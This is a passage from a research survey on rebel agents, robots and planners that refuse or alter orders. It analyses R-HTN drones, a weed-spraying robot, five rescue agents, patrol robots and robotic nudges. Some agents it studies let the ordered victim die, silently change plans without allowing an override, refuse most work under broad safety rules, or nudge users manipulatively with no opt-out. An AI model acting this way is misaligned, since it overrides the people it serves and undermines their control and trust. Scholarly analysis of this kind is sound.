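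| Safety hazard | Ethics and safety | Normative permissibility | Safety; robot safety | Safety |
| Conflict with the agent's own motivation | Team solidarity and trust; believability; self-actualization | None | None | Task violation |
| Inability or priority | None | Knowledge; capacity; priority and timing | Priority; unavailability; inability; not my job | Impasse; oversubscription |

Two entries fit none of the rows. Briggs and Scheutz's test of social role concerns who may give the order, so an order can fail it even when the task is harmless and the robot has time to do it. Differential information explains why the agent and the human disagree, but isn't itself a reason to refuse. The warehouse robot stops because of the danger, and would have no reason to stop for a harmless poster behind its partner.

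Researchers disagree most sharply over whether inability is a reason to rebel. Dannenhauer and colleagues list an impasse among the reasons for rebellion, and Mohammad and colleagues say that an agent without enough fuel to reach its destination should refuse to go. In the program that Boggs and colleagues built, however, the agent rebels only when a goal is possible but undesirable, and it removes an impossible goal without rebelling. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues take a similar view, classing lack of ability as an excuse. This second view is right about clear cases, such as a robot with an empty battery.

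The fuel example is less clear, because the agent could set off and run out halfway. It refuses to attempt a trip it can't complete, so its reason is that the vehicle would be stranded, which is a reason against something it could do. The classification matters in practice in Boggs and colleagues' program, where the agent informs its operator when it rebels, but the procedure for impossible goals has no such step. An operator who has given an impossible order needs a message at least as much.

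The empty cells in the row for the agent's own motivation reflect a different disagreement, about whether to include cases that depend on what the agent wants. Briggs and Scheutz's robot has obligations and safety rules but no wishes, and none of the ten refusals in the 2026 paper depends on what the robot would like. Aha and Coman want to include such cases because some of their agents are characters in stories, and a character without wishes would be a poor one. For a guide robot, Mirsky and Stone's restriction is more sensible. A case can also fit more than one row. Dannenhauer and colleagues imagine a delivery drone that abandons its package to fly a car-crash victim to hospital because it has "a strong internal motivation" to preserve life. The motivation is the drone's own, but it is also an ethical principle that most operators would share.

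Researchers also differ on how strong a reason must be to justify a refusal. Under Briggs and Scheutz's safety principle, a possible harm is enough unless an exception applies. Taken literally, this would excuse a robot from most physical work, since almost any movement might hurt someone. Mohammad and colleagues compare goals with one another, so an agent may reject a goal if achieving it would undo two others it has already achieved. Boggs and colleagues have the agent weigh a goal's good effects against its bad ones and consider how much the supervisor wants it. Briggs and Scheutz's rule works well for a robot at the edge of a surface, where falling has no benefit. In the simulation with the weeds, most goals have at least one bad effect, so a drone following this rule would refuse most of its work.

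## How working agents decide to depart from an order

An agent with a reason to disobey an order still needs a rule for when that reason should override the order. The simplest rule is a threshold, which Aha and Coman write as `if (discontent > 5) rebel();`. The program tracks its discontent as a number and rebels as soon as that number exceeds five.

A threshold lets small grievances add up to a refusal. Suppose a household robot adds one point each time its owner sends it to clean a floor it has just cleaned, and refuses once the total exceeds five. It obeys five times and refuses the sixth, although the sixth order is no worse than the first. The limit of five has no clear meaning until a designer has decided what counts as a grievance, how many points it adds, and whether the total ever falls. Two robots with the same threshold could therefore differ greatly in how readily they refuse.

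Aha and Coman raise the threshold only as a question, along with other possible triggers. A single occurrence might be enough, whatever the total, or the agent might check a set of conditions, as Briggs and Scheutz's robot does with its five tests. Aha and Coman also ask whether the agent should respond to the state it observes or to one it predicts. A drone that predicts a storm can refuse to enter it, whereas one that responds only to what it observes leaves after flying in. The prediction could be a plain calculation about the environment or work through a simulated emotion, such as fear of what might happen.

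In the weed-spraying simulation that Boggs and colleagues built, a drone objects whenever it detects an endangered plant within range of its spray. The program then decides at random whether the operator accepts the objection and, if the operator insists, whether the drone gives in. This let the experimenters set how stubborn each side was, but the outcome doesn't depend on the merits of the order. The same drone may give in when three endangered plants are at risk and keep objecting when only one is.

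### Directives as true-or-false tests

R-HTN, the planning program that Muñoz-Avila and colleagues published in February 2026, uses a yes-or-no test in place of the threshold. A directive is a function δ: *S* → {True, False}, where *S* is the set of all states. It returns True for a state that the agent must not be in, and a single True makes the program change its plan.

The simulation has ten hazard zones, and the agent has one directive for each, δ₀ to δ₉. When drone 5 is inside hazard zone 7, for example, the state is *s* = {at(5, (10, 11)), red(7, (10, 11), 2)}, where the final 2 is the zone's width and height in squares. In this state, δ₇(*s*) = True.

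To look ahead, the agent also needs to know where its plan leads. Let πₙ be the next *n* actions of the plan, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. The predicted state πₙ(*s*) comes from applying them in order:

π₁(*s*) = *a*₁(*s*), and πₙ(*s*) = *a*ₙ(πₙ₋₁(*s*)) for *n* > 1.

With this notation, Muñoz-Avila and colleagues define three kinds of discrepancy:

| Kind | In the drone simulation | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The drone is in a hazard zone | δ(*s*) = True |
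| Projected | The drone will reach a hazard zone | δ(πₙ(*s*)) = True |
| Adaptive | The drone turns to avoid the zone | δ(π′ₙ(*s*)) = False and π′(*s*) ⊨ *g* |

In the last row, π′ is a repaired version of the plan, and π′(*s*) ⊨ *g* means that the user's goal *g* is true in the state where the repaired plan ends. "Adaptive discrepancy" is an odd name, since the condition describes a plan that no longer has the discrepancy. The formula for a projected discrepancy tests only the state after the *n*th action, so it can miss an earlier discrepancy when *n* is larger than 1. For example, an agent that checked only the state three moves ahead could approve a plan that enters a zone on the second move and leaves it by the third. The agent would have to run the test for every number of moves up to *n*. R-HTN avoids the problem by looking one move ahead.

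### The repair step

R-HTN is an ordinary online HTN planner with one extra procedure, which runs just before the drone acts:

1. The planner reaches a task that the drone can execute directly, such as "down", and confirms that the drone can perform it in the present state.
2. It tests every directive on the present state. If one returns True, a repair procedure rewrites the task list.
3. If none does, it computes the state that the action would produce, without moving the drone, and tests every directive on that. If one returns True, a second repair procedure rewrites the task list.
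4. If either procedure has changed the list, the planner starts again with the new list. Otherwise the drone performs the action and observes the result.

The planner restarts after a repair, so it also tests the replacement action before the drone performs it. A badly written repair could waste time, but it couldn't send the drone into a zone that the planner can predict.

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues work through the case of drone 3, which is on its way to the pink square. Its task list is (down(3), reach(3, pink)), and the square below it lies in a hazard zone. The present state breaks no directive, but the predicted one does, so the second repair procedure runs. It first collects *A*(*s*), the set of actions that the drone could take without breaking a directive:

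*A*(*s*) = {up(3), left(3), right(3)}

It then picks the action that leaves the drone closest to its goal:

*a* = arg min dist(*a*(*s*), *g*), taken over all *a* in *A*(*s*)

Distance here is Manhattan distance, the number of columns plus rows between two squares. Suppose the drone is at (12, 8) and the pink square is at (9, 14). Moving left would leave the drone 2 columns and 6 rows away, a distance of 8, while moving up or right would leave a distance of 10. The procedure therefore replaces "down" with "left", and the new task list is (left(3), reach(3, pink)). The drone moves one square left, and the planner plans the rest of the route from there. If the zone has vanished by then, the drone can take the route it would have taken anyway.

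In this example the detour doesn't lengthen the route, because "left" brings the drone as close to its goal as "down" would have. The rule works less well if the pink square is directly below the drone with the zone in between. Up, left and right then all leave the drone equally far from the square, and the distance rule alone can't choose between them. If the drone goes up, the planner may send it back down, and the drone could repeat this until its energy ran out or the zone moved.

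The procedure above describes what Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call the Adaptive agent. They also built a Nonadaptive agent, which uses the same directives but makes no repair. When its next move would break a directive, it stops and waits for a new command. Both agents depart from the user's order to avoid breaking a directive, but only the Adaptive agent keeps the user's goal. The Adaptive agent would also have to stop if a drone were boxed in, but this never happens in the simulation because there is always a gap between hazard zones.

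### Drones and a cowardly treasure hunter

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues tested both agents against a Compliant agent, which ignores the directives. Their first test, O-RESCHU, is a version of RESCHU, a simulator built to study how overload affects people who control several unmanned vehicles. On a 20-by-20 grid, five drones set out from one square to destinations that a simulated user picks at random from seven. Each drone has 38 energy points, enough for the longest direct journey on the map. A move into, out of or within a hazard zone uses 20 points instead of the usual one. At every tick, each zone may jump to another place, with a probability that they varied from 0 to 50 per cent in steps of five. They ran 100 episodes for each type of agent at each probability.

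Adaptive drones reached 4 to 4.5 of their five destinations on average, compared with 2 to 3 for Compliant drones and 2 to 2.5 for Nonadaptive ones. Compliant drones broke a directive 4 to 6 times per episode, while the other two types never did. The five Compliant drones together also used the most energy, 140 to 160 points per episode, almost twice as much as the Adaptive drones. Nonadaptive drones used the least because they often gave up. Adaptive drones sometimes missed a destination because a zone settled on it or because they ran out of energy on the way round.

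The simulation made any result other than zero broken directives unlikely. Zones never appear on top of a drone, so a drone that checks its next move can't end up in one unexpectedly. The result does confirm that the program works as its designers intended.

The Compliant drones also face a harsh penalty for entering a zone. A drone needs 40 points to fly into a zone and out again, more than it starts with, so entering one ends the journey unless the destination is inside the zone or the zone moves away in time. With a milder penalty, the Compliant drones would have reached more destinations and the Adaptive drones' lead would have been smaller.

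The second test, MONSTER, uses the same grid and repair rule for a game character. Monsters replace the hazard zones, and seven piles of five gold coins replace the destinations. The simulated player sends the character to one pile and then to another. If the character meets a monster, they fight to the death. Each starts with ten health points, and in every round one of them loses a point, with equal probability. The character has an even chance of winning its first fight but will usually be too weak to win a second.

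The only directive is to stay out of any square with a monster in it. The Adaptive character walks around monsters and abandons the task if one is standing on the gold. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues call this a cowardly personality. The Adaptive character never died, reached the most gold piles and collected the most coins. The Compliant character died in more than half of the episodes and collected about as much gold as the Nonadaptive one, which gave up whenever a monster was in its way.

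The same few lines of code make a drone cautious and a game character cowardly. The two cases differ only in what the directive protects and in how people would describe the behaviour. This may be useful to designers who want characters with a personality, since they can alter that personality by changing a test in the code.

It is debatable how much of this is rebellion. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues concede that a designer could build the rule about hazard zones into the planner as an ordinary safety constraint, so that it never considers a route through a zone and needs no special deliberation. They say a drone would show rebellious behaviour if it concluded that it had to cross a hazard zone to avoid a crash, but R-HTN can't yet reach that conclusion. The experiments show that an agent can keep to a prohibition and still deliver most of what the user asked for. They don't compare R-HTN with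 a planner that has the prohibition built in, which might do just as well.

### When an achieved goal comes undone

R-HTN's reasons to rebel come from its directives, so a designer must know in advance which states to forbid. The gardening robot that Mohammad and colleagues built relies on its goals instead, and it begins to question its orders when one of them undoes a goal that had already been met.

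In their example, the robot's five goals are to remove two weeds and preserve three native plants. When it sprays the weed at (3, 2), it also kills the native plant at (4, 3), and this discrepancy makes it check its remaining goals. It infers that spraying the second weed, at (1, 4), would probably kill the native plants at (0, 4) and (1, 5). It therefore tells the human that it is rebelling, deletes the goal of removing that weed and continues with the rest. It achieves three of its five goals, because one weed is gone and two native plants survive. A robot that sprays both weeds kills all three native plants and achieves only two goals.

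The robot questions its orders only after it has lost a plant. That loss matters in a garden of endangered species, and waiting for a failure would be unacceptable where the first one could injure somebody. The advantage is that the designer does not need to write a rule about native plants. The robot's reason for questioning an order comes from its goals, so it would react in the same way if it undid another kind of goal.

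Mohammad and colleagues tested the idea on a 6-by-6 grid with plants placed at random. They ran 2,000 scenarios, 100 for each number of goals from 1 to 20. The rebel agent achieved a larger share of its goals than an agent that never refuses. However, this measure favors the rebel, because it counts every goal equally and most of what the rebel protects is itself a goal. When a spray would remove one weed and kill two native plants, refusing scores better. Refusing can score worse when several weeds surround one native plant, because leaving them all unsprayed saves one goal and gives up several.

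The 2020 paper also proposes that the robot should learn why the plant died, but its experiment didn't include learning. *Computational Metacognition* (Cox, Mohammad and colleagues, 2021) carried out that part. Its agent starts with a faulty model of its spray, in which herbicide affects only the target square. When a plant next to the target dies, the agent looks for an explanation and finds none. The agent expects to find an explanation whenever it looks for the cause of a discrepancy, so this is a second kind of failure, in its reasoning rather than in the garden.

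A separate cycle in the program monitors the agent's reasoning and detects this failure. It searches a library of past explanations and finds one that fits: the agent sprayed, nobody else was nearby, and its knowledge of spraying is incomplete. It then sets a goal of learning what spraying does. FOIL, a standard learning program that derives general rules from examples, compares the cases the agent has met. If the dead plant stood directly north of the target, FOIL produces the rule that spraying a square has the same effect on the square to its north. The agent adds this effect to its model and can then predict that a planned spray will kill a plant there.

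The agent's explanation determines what it does next, as it did with the drone that lost energy in a storm. If the agent had seen another gardener spraying beside the dead plant, that would have explained the death, and the agent would have had no reason to learn about its own spray. It could then have adopted the goal of stopping the other gardener from doing it again.

Cox and colleagues ran two experiments of 2,000 trials each on a 10-by-10 grid, again with 1 to 20 goals. Native plants made up 75 per cent of the plants in the first experiment and 60 per cent in the second. In both, the learning agent achieved more of its goals than a standard agent that sprayed every weed and never learned. Its lead was smaller in the second because native plants stood next to weeds less often and the faulty model did less damage.

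These experiments don't show how much of the lead came from rebellion. The rebelling agent learns how far herbicide spreads, which lets it make better plans as well as refuse harmful goals, while the standard agent neither learns nor refuses. A third agent that learned but obeyed every order would have helped separate these effects. Even with better plans, some weeds leave the agent no good option. Cox and colleagues describe a weed at the edge of the garden with a native plant beside it. The agent could spare the plant only by spraying from the path outside, which the rules don't allow.

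### Five ways to run a rescue

A drone in O-RESCHU has one order and a set of prohibitions. *Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026) considers a harder case, in which an agent can do something good that nobody ordered. A rescue vehicle moves over a grid that contains victims, hazard zones and a safe haven. The user assigns it one victim, but it may come across others on the way. It can carry two people at a time and can save each victim only before that victim's deadline.

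The paper compares five agents that share one HTN planner and differ only in how they repair their task lists:

- The amoral agent goes to the assigned victim by the direct route and ignores both the hazards and the other victims.
- The utilitarian agent judges actions by their consequences and picks up another victim on the way whenever a formula says that this improves the outcome.
- The deontic agent follows a moral rule whatever the consequences. It goes only for the assigned victim and keeps out of hazard zones.
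- The utilitarian-deontic agent stops for other victims and also keeps out of hazard zones.
- The dutiful agent does the same, but stops for others only if it can still save the assigned victim.

The deontic repair is similar to the one in R-HTN. Before each move, the agent checks whether a different move would lead to a state that is morally preferable because it isn't in a hazard zone. If so, the agent makes that move instead and leaves the rest of its task list unchanged.

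The utilitarian repair needs the formula. The agent gives each state a score:

*U*(*s*′) = 100 × rescued(*s*′) + 50 × carrying(*s*′) − 100 × dead(*s*′) − hazardExposure(*s*′) − time(*s*′)

When its next task is a move and it has room on board, the agent looks for victims within five squares who are not in a hazard zone and not already on its list. For each one, it predicts the state *s*′ that would result from driving there and picking the victim up. If *U*(*s*′) > *U*(*s*), it puts this rescue at the front of its task list and rebuilds the rest of the list.

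The two agents that combine concerns add conditions to this test. The utilitarian-deontic agent accepts an extra victim *v* if

Allowed(*s*, *v*) ∧ *U*(*s*′) > *U*(*s*),

where Allowed means that the victim isn't in a hazard zone. The dutiful agent requires

Allowed(*s*, *v*) ∧ CanStillSucceed(*s*, *v*) ∧ *U*(*s*′) > *U*(*s*),

where CanStillSucceed means that the vehicle could go to *v* first and still reach the assigned victim in time. It also makes at most one extra rescue per mission.

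In these rules, Allowed doesn't change which victims an agent may pick up, because the utilitarian agent already passes over anyone inside a hazard zone. The utilitarian-deontic agent differs in its route, going around a hazard that the utilitarian agent would drive through to reach a victim on the far side.

### John, Sheila and Max

The paper illustrates the agents with an example involving three victims. The user orders the vehicle to rescue John, who is in the far corner of the grid. Sheila is closer but off the route. Max can be picked up after John.

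The amoral agent drives straight towards John through the hazard zones. The utilitarian agent starts out the same way, but when it notices Sheila it turns towards her, again through hazards, and John dies when his deadline expires. The deontic agent avoids the hazards and rescues John. The utilitarian-deontic agent avoids the hazards but goes to Sheila, and John dies. The dutiful agent works out that John would die if it went to Sheila, so it passes her, rescues John and then picks up Max.

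As an invented example, suppose the vehicle is 30 moves from John, who has 35 units of time left, and 4 moves from Sheila over safe ground. Picking her up adds 50 points for carrying a victim and subtracts 4 for the time, so the utilitarian agent gains 46 points and diverts to her. John is then 32 moves away with 31 units left, so he dies before the vehicle can reach him.

John's death would lose the agent 100 points, more than it gained, but the calculation leaves this out because the imagined state *s*′ is the state at the moment the vehicle picks up Sheila, when John is still alive. A pickup is worth 50 points and the detour is short, so the agent will nearly always stop. The total could be negative if someone's deadline expired during the detour or if the route there had many hazards.

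The comparison *U*(*s*′) > *U*(*s*) is a threshold, set at a gain of zero. Because one pickup adds 50 points and travelling always subtracts some, a designer who required a gain of at least 50 would rule out practically every detour. How readily the agent abandons John therefore depends on a number the designer chose, as it would with a threshold on discontent.

A longer forecast would count John's death, but it wouldn't necessarily send the vehicle to John. If the vehicle can save only one of the two, the formula values them equally, adding 100 points for the rescue and subtracting 100 for the death. The vehicle should then take whichever route has the lower penalty or lets it save a third person. The formula doesn't account for the user having asked for John. In the dutiful agent, CanStillSucceed does, because it refers only to the assigned victim.

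### One thousand rescues

Muñoz-Avila and colleagues ran all five agents on 1,000 random scenarios. Each scenario had a grid of 20 by 20 squares, five victims, one of whom was assigned, and five hazard zones of 4 by 4 squares. Every victim had a deadline of 45 units of time. In one condition, a move into a hazard square took six units instead of one. In the other, it took one unit but still counted as a violation of the moral rule. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the vehicle saved the assigned victim.

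| Agent | Hazards cost extra time | Hazards cost no extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Amoral | 0.726 | 1.000 |
| Utilitarian | Lowest of the five | 0.633 |
| Deontic | 0.813 | 0.811 |
| Utilitarian-deontic | Low | 0.507 |
| Dutiful | 0.812 | 0.811 |

When hazards cost extra time, the deontic agent carries out the user's order more often than the amoral agent, even though carrying out the order is the amoral agent's only goal. The direct route has fewer squares but can take longer. A 30-square route that crosses four hazard squares takes 50 time units, and the victim dies after 45. A detour that adds ten safe squares but avoids the hazards takes only 40.

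The second condition removes this side effect. The longest journey on the grid is 38 moves, so a vehicle that drives straight to its victim always arrives in time, and the amoral agent scores 1.000. This result shows that avoiding hazards improves obedience only when hazards also cause delay.

The deontic and dutiful agents score about 0.81 in both conditions, and the hazard rule probably explains most of their failures. Neither agent entered a hazard square in any scenario, and the vehicle has to be on a victim's square to pick the victim up. The five zones of 16 squares cover at most 80 of the grid's 400 squares, and slightly fewer when zones overlap. If victims can be anywhere, nearly one assigned victim in five is inside a zone, and these agents leave that person there. Refusing to rescue someone is much more serious than taking a detour. Whether it is right depends on whether the vehicle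 is protecting a human crew, and the simulation doesn't include one.

Without the time penalty, the utilitarian agent failed its assigned victim in 37 per cent of scenarios. The amoral agent never failed in the same scenarios, so all of these failures came from the utilitarian agent's detours to help other victims. The utilitarian-deontic agent did even worse, because it lost time going round hazards as well as on detours.

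Muñoz-Avila and colleagues conclude that keeping a commitment is a dimension of moral rebellion separate from weighing consequences and following rules. The comparison between the last two agents supports this. Both avoid hazards and stop for extra victims, but the dutiful agent saved its assigned victim in 81 per cent of scenarios, compared with 51 per cent for the utilitarian-deontic agent. The dutiful agent also rescued more people overall, 1.540 per mission against 1.361 without the penalty.

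That last result suggests that the utilitarian agent forecasts poorly, since it aims to save as many people as possible yet saves fewer than the agent that keeps its promise. CanStillSucceed gives the assigned victim priority, but it also makes the dutiful agent the only one that checks how an extra pickup would affect a later rescue, and the experiment can't show which of these helped more. A fairer test would use a utilitarian agent that calculates the outcome of the whole mission. That agent might well rescue as many people as the dutiful agent while abandoning the assigned victim more often. The paper attributes the failures to "purely utilitarian reasoning", but they happened at least partly because the agent didn't calculate far enough ahead.

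The dutiful agent, which has the best overall results, rebels rather mildly. It collects Max without being asked, but only after saving John as ordered. The utilitarian and utilitarian-deontic agents rebel more strongly, because they let the assigned victim die to save someone else.

### What the simulations leave out

All these agents act in small grids where they can read exactly the information they need. A drone can check whether it is in a hazard zone by comparing coordinates. R-HTN accepts any directive that returns True or False, but someone must write the test. A test for theft would need to establish who owns the item and whether the owner has agreed to give it up, which is much harder than comparing two positions.

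Programmers also write the repairs by hand. R-HTN's two repair procedures are specific to each simulation, and picking the move that ends nearest the goal makes sense only for agents that travel. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in the rescue agents, whose rules refer to victims, hazard zones and movement. An office assistant that objects to sending a misleading email would need different repairs, such as rewriting the message or asking for the missing facts. The general method would carry over, but it doesn't include a definition of a good alternative to an order.

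The simulated drones always reach the square they choose. In a wind, a drone that tries to move up might end up in the square above or the one beside it. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues think R-HTN would still work if the drone rejected every move that might end in a hazard zone. They leave open what to do if a 95 per cent chance of staying out is good enough. An agent that accepted such odds would again need a threshold, this time on probability, and its designer would have to decide how much risk the user's goal is worth.

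Looking one move ahead is enough only because a drone can always turn back. If it couldn't, it might make a series of safe moves into a pocket between zones and find no safe way out. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues propose looking further ahead in such cases.

None of these experiments involved people. Simulated users gave the orders at random, so the results don't show whether a person would be surprised by a detour or want an explanation. R-HTN neither explains its departures nor lets the user override them, and Muñoz-Avila and colleagues list both features as future work. Whether a silent change of plan counts as expressing rebellion is a separate question from how the agent decides on it.

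The hardest problem for these agents is a conflict between directives. R-HTN checks its directives in order and repairs the plan for the first one that returns True. This does no harm with ten hazard zones, because all ten directives forbid the same kind of thing. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compare the general case to a driverless car that must either swerve and endanger its passenger or go straight and endanger several pedestrians. With one directive for the passenger and another for the pedestrians, the program would act on whichever came first in its list.

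## Whom the agent opposes and who starts the dispute

A drone with a rule against entering hazard zones applies it no matter who gives the order, but people take into account who is asking. When Cara says no to her parents, she defies people who expect her to obey, whereas saying no to a friend would only be declining. The meaning of a refusal therefore depends on how much authority the Interactor (the one being refused) has.

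### Interactors and their authority

An agent that refuses a commander's order puts its own judgement above that of someone entitled to decide, so it needs a strong reason, such as the safety principle that Briggs and Scheutz gave their robot.

An operator controls the machine and usually answers for what it does, so a refusal affects who is to blame. If a rescue drone won't take off and a lost hiker dies, the operator can fairly say that he gave the right order. Slavkovik and colleagues therefore include carefully tracking "liability transfers" in responsible non-compliance.

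A teammate can ask a robot to do something but cannot order it to. In Briggs and Scheutz's scheme, the robot may refuse a teammate's request solely because its social role does not oblige it to comply. This kind of refusal is the easiest to justify, though it may still harm the working relationship.

A majority, like the one in Cara's line experiment, exerts pressure just by agreeing and gives no orders, so an agent that holds out against it violates no duty to obey.

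The Interactor can also be a program, such as a game's drama manager, which has complete authority over the story. A character that defies the drama manager may not be disobeying any human.

Mirsky argues that people may see an agent as having higher status and power if it refuses a command in order to prevent harm or serve a shared goal. The argument draws on a study of power in human-robot interaction by Hou and colleagues. By refusing, the agent shows competence, which gives it what Hou and colleagues call expert power. But Mirsky warns that disobedience that contradicts human intuition may erode trust even when the outcome is good.

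Rebellion is always against someone in particular. A drone that refuses to enter a hazard zone disobeys its user, even though it does exactly what its programmer intended. Mirsky uses this distinction between user and developer to answer the objection that a machine can't really disobey because its developers programmed the refusal.

### Four combinations, two names

Aha and Coman's dimension of focus concerns whose behaviour is in dispute. Rebellion is inward-oriented when it is about the agent's own behaviour, as when the agent refuses to do something, and outward-oriented when the agent objects to the Interactor's behaviour. Coman and Aha's 2018 definition includes the same distinction.

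Interaction initiation concerns who began the exchange that led to the rebellion. Rebellion is reactive if the Interactor began the exchange, typically with a request, and proactive if the agent began it by objecting to behaviour, attitudes or a general situation that it considers a problem.

| | Reactive | Proactive |
|---|---|---|
| Inward-oriented | Non-compliance: Cara says no to her parents' request | Non-conformity: Cara doesn't go along with the majority's wrong answer |
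| Outward-oriented | No name: a manager asks an assistant to proofread a report, and it objects that he has left out an accident | No name: Cara leads a protest campaign |

The proofreading example is invented, because Aha and Coman give no clear case of outward-oriented rebellion that is also reactive. They don't explain why the outward cells lack names, but the likely reason is that they adapted the other two names, "non-compliance" and "non-conformity", from social influence theory. In that theory, compliance means giving in to a request and conformity means adjusting to a group. Both words describe someone under influence, so they don't apply to an agent that is trying to exert influence by objecting to another's conduct.

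"Non-conformity" is also too narrow a name for its cell, which covers all inward-oriented, proactive rebellion. The term suggests only a refusal to fit in. Suppose a robot smells gas while mopping a floor, stops, and tells its owner that it won't continue. The robot started the dispute, and the dispute is about its own behaviour, but the robot isn't refusing to fit in.

Chatbots offer a better example of non-conformity. Mirsky writes that OpenAI began testing its models for sycophancy after an update made ChatGPT excessively agreeable. In her view, a less sycophantic model overrides a user's implicit command to give agreeable answers. If the user seems to expect agreement but hasn't asked for it, the model's disagreement is a form of non-conformity.

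Some cases fall into more than one cell. In episode 5, which Aha and Coman class as proactive, Cara's rebellion is inward-oriented because she refuses to continue her own work, but it is also outward-oriented because she wants her supervisor to delay the release.

Who began an exchange can be just as unclear. In experiments like Asch's, the experimenter asks each participant for an answer, so Cara speaks because the experimenter asked her to. Episode 3 counts as proactive only because the Interactor is the majority, which asked her nothing. A similar problem arises when a drone gets an order at noon and refuses to continue at one o'clock, after noticing a storm. Whether the user or the drone began that exchange depends on whether it starts with the order or with the storm.

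Mirsky and Stone use the attributes in Coman and Aha's framework to describe intelligent disobedience as proactive. This looks wrong for the standard example, since a guide dog that won't step into the road is rejecting a command, which is reactive. Mirsky and Stone may mean that the robot takes the initiative in working out its handler's plan and looking for a better one. A smart cane that suggests another route shows initiative in this sense, even if its user chose the original route a moment earlier.

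### Deciding whether to correct a person

An agent that objects to what a person is doing must first decide whether the person is making a mistake. Someone who departs from a plan may have forgotten it or know something the agent doesn't. Hiatt, Harrison and Trafton, in *Accommodating Human Variability in Human-Robot Teams through Theory of Mind* (2011), built robots that look for the most likely cause of an unexpected action.

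Theory of mind is the ability to understand what others believe, want and intend. The robots' version runs on ACT-R/E, a computer model of how people perceive, think and act. Trafton and colleagues describe in *ACT-R/E* how the model learns this ability from two tasks that psychologists give to small children. In the simpler task, a child puts a marble in one box and leaves the room, and a second child moves it to another box. The model must work out where the first child thinks the marble is. At first it assumes that she shares its beliefs, but rewards for correct answers gradually teach it to set its own knowledge aside.

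In the harder task, a kitten replaces the marble and crawls from one box to the other while the child is away. She wants to put a piece of fish under the empty box, and the model must predict which box she will choose. The model first identifies her mistaken belief about where the kitten is. It then runs its own decision-making with that belief in place of the truth to determine what it would do.

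The robots use the same method on patrol. A robot and a person have orders to patrol the south area next, but new orders send them west instead. When the time comes, the person heads south. The robot simulates the beliefs she could hold and finds that she would go west if she remembered the new orders and south if she had the old ones in mind. It infers that she has forgotten the change and reminds her.

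Hiatt and her co-authors compared this robot with two others. One pointed out any difference between what the person did and what it expected, and the other silently followed the person. Thirty-five participants watched videos of the robots in a patrol scenario and an office scenario, each with two situations in which the person did something unexpected. They rated each robot from 1 to 7.

| Robot | Intelligence | Naturalness |
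|---|---|---|
| Works out the cause, then responds | 6.24 | 5.67 |
| Points out every difference | 5.00 | 4.64 |
| Follows silently | 2.81 | 3.28 |

The participants preferred the robot that worked out the cause, but most of its gain over the silent robot came from speaking at all. On intelligence, for example, the robot that only pointed out differences scored 2.19 points more than the silent one, and working out the cause added another 1.24. The participants were watching someone else being corrected, and a person who has just gone the wrong way may welcome the correction less.

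In the patrol example, the robot was right about the orders. The case is harder if the person heads south because the commander has phoned her with a further change. A robot that points out every difference would tell her she was wrong. A robot with theory of mind could consider that she knows something it doesn't, but only if that possibility is among the beliefs it simulates.

*Robust Planning for Human-Robot Joint Tasks* describes a later program in which a robot anticipates when its partner's beliefs will diverge from the facts and decides whether and when to communicate to correct them. If the robot told its partner about the new orders as soon as she missed them, it would have nothing to object to later.

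The patrol robot is an outward-oriented, proactive rebel under the 2017 definition because it challenges its partner's behaviour without anyone asking it to. It rebels against its teammate while obeying the commander, whose orders it is defending.

### Nudges and manipulation

The patrol robot objects because its partner has departed from a plan. *Robotic Nudges* (Borenstein and Arkin, 2016) considers robots that try to make people behave more ethically. The term "nudge" comes from Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who use it for subtle attempts to influence behaviour without legal or regulatory means. For instance, many cash machines return the card before they dispense the money, so that customers don't leave the card behind.

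That nudge benefits the person it influences, but Borenstein and Arkin are interested in nudges that mainly benefit somebody else. A robot might tap a parent absorbed in work to draw attention to a child who has been watching television alone for hours. It might smile when children share their toys and look disappointed when one of them refuses. It could also check an adult's calendar for free time and suggest that she help with a literacy campaign. They take their idea of better behaviour from the philosopher John Rawls, who held that inequalities are unjust unless they benefit everyone, and the least advantaged in particular.

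The main objection is that a nudge manipulates people. Thaler and Sunstein say that nudges work by guiding quick, instinctive reactions rather than deliberate thought. A nudge can therefore change what someone does without giving her a reason she could consider and reject. Borenstein and Arkin accept that this may show too little respect for persons, and that good motives might not be enough to justify it. They also worry about abuse, since the same techniques can push people to overspend or to vote for a particular candidate. Robots make both worries more serious, because a physical machine probably influences its user more than an app does. Arkin and others were exploring the hypothesis that subtle cues from a robot work better than a lecture. If they are right, the most effective nudges may be the ones people are least likely to notice.

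Borenstein and Arkin reply that people are forgetful, distracted and sometimes irrational, so nudging is arguably justified in at least some circumstances. Most people already accept it for children and for adults with diminished capacity. A robot's influence is also easier to reverse than a drug that alters someone's moral character, because the user can switch the robot off. For rational adults, much depends on how much control the user has, and Borenstein and Arkin compare three designs:

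- Under "opt in", the robot nudges only in the ways that the user has selected.
- Under "opt out", the robot nudges by default until the user changes the setting.
- Under "no way out", the user can't turn the nudging off, just as drivers can't turn off the speed limiters on certain cars.

"Opt in" is the easiest to defend against the objection, because a person who has asked for reminders about charity has little reason to complain of manipulation. But it also removes most of the rebellion, since the robot is doing what its user told it to do. "No way out" keeps the rebellion but is the hardest to defend. Its defenders have to argue that the good of society outweighs the user's freedom, and the user's only choice is not to buy the robot. "Opt out" is in between. It takes advantage of people's tendency to keep the default setting, and Borenstein and Arkin note the risk that users will feel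 the technology is controlling them.

The user's consent also doesn't cover everyone the robot might influence. Parents may opt in to a robot that encourages sharing by looking disappointed, but it will also look disappointed at the neighbours' children, whose parents may not have agreed.

A robot can avoid much of the charge of manipulation by objecting openly. Borenstein and Arkin count the spoken request "please stop doing that" as a nudge too, though a blunt one. The person can ask why and disagree, which she can't do if the robot tilts its head and she doesn't consciously notice. But an open rebuke is more likely to anger her, and she may start avoiding the robot.

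Borenstein and Arkin don't say whether robots should nudge people towards ethical behaviour. They say their aim is to draw attention to the difficulties. In a later paper on robots that would encourage empathy, they still regard nudging for the good of society as more controversial than nudging for the user's own good.

### The party opposed and the party served

An agent often opposes a party other than the one it serves. For example, a robot that taps a busy parent opposes the parent for the child's sake. Either party can change while the other stays the same.

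| Case | Party opposed | Party served |
|---|---|---|
| Cara would rather not take a new position | Her employer | Herself |
| Cara refuses a task that would strain her team | Whoever assigned the task | Her teammates |
| A guide dog won't step into the road | Its handler | Its handler |
| A robot taps a busy parent | The parent | The child |
| Cara leads a protest campaign | The dominant group | Her own social group |

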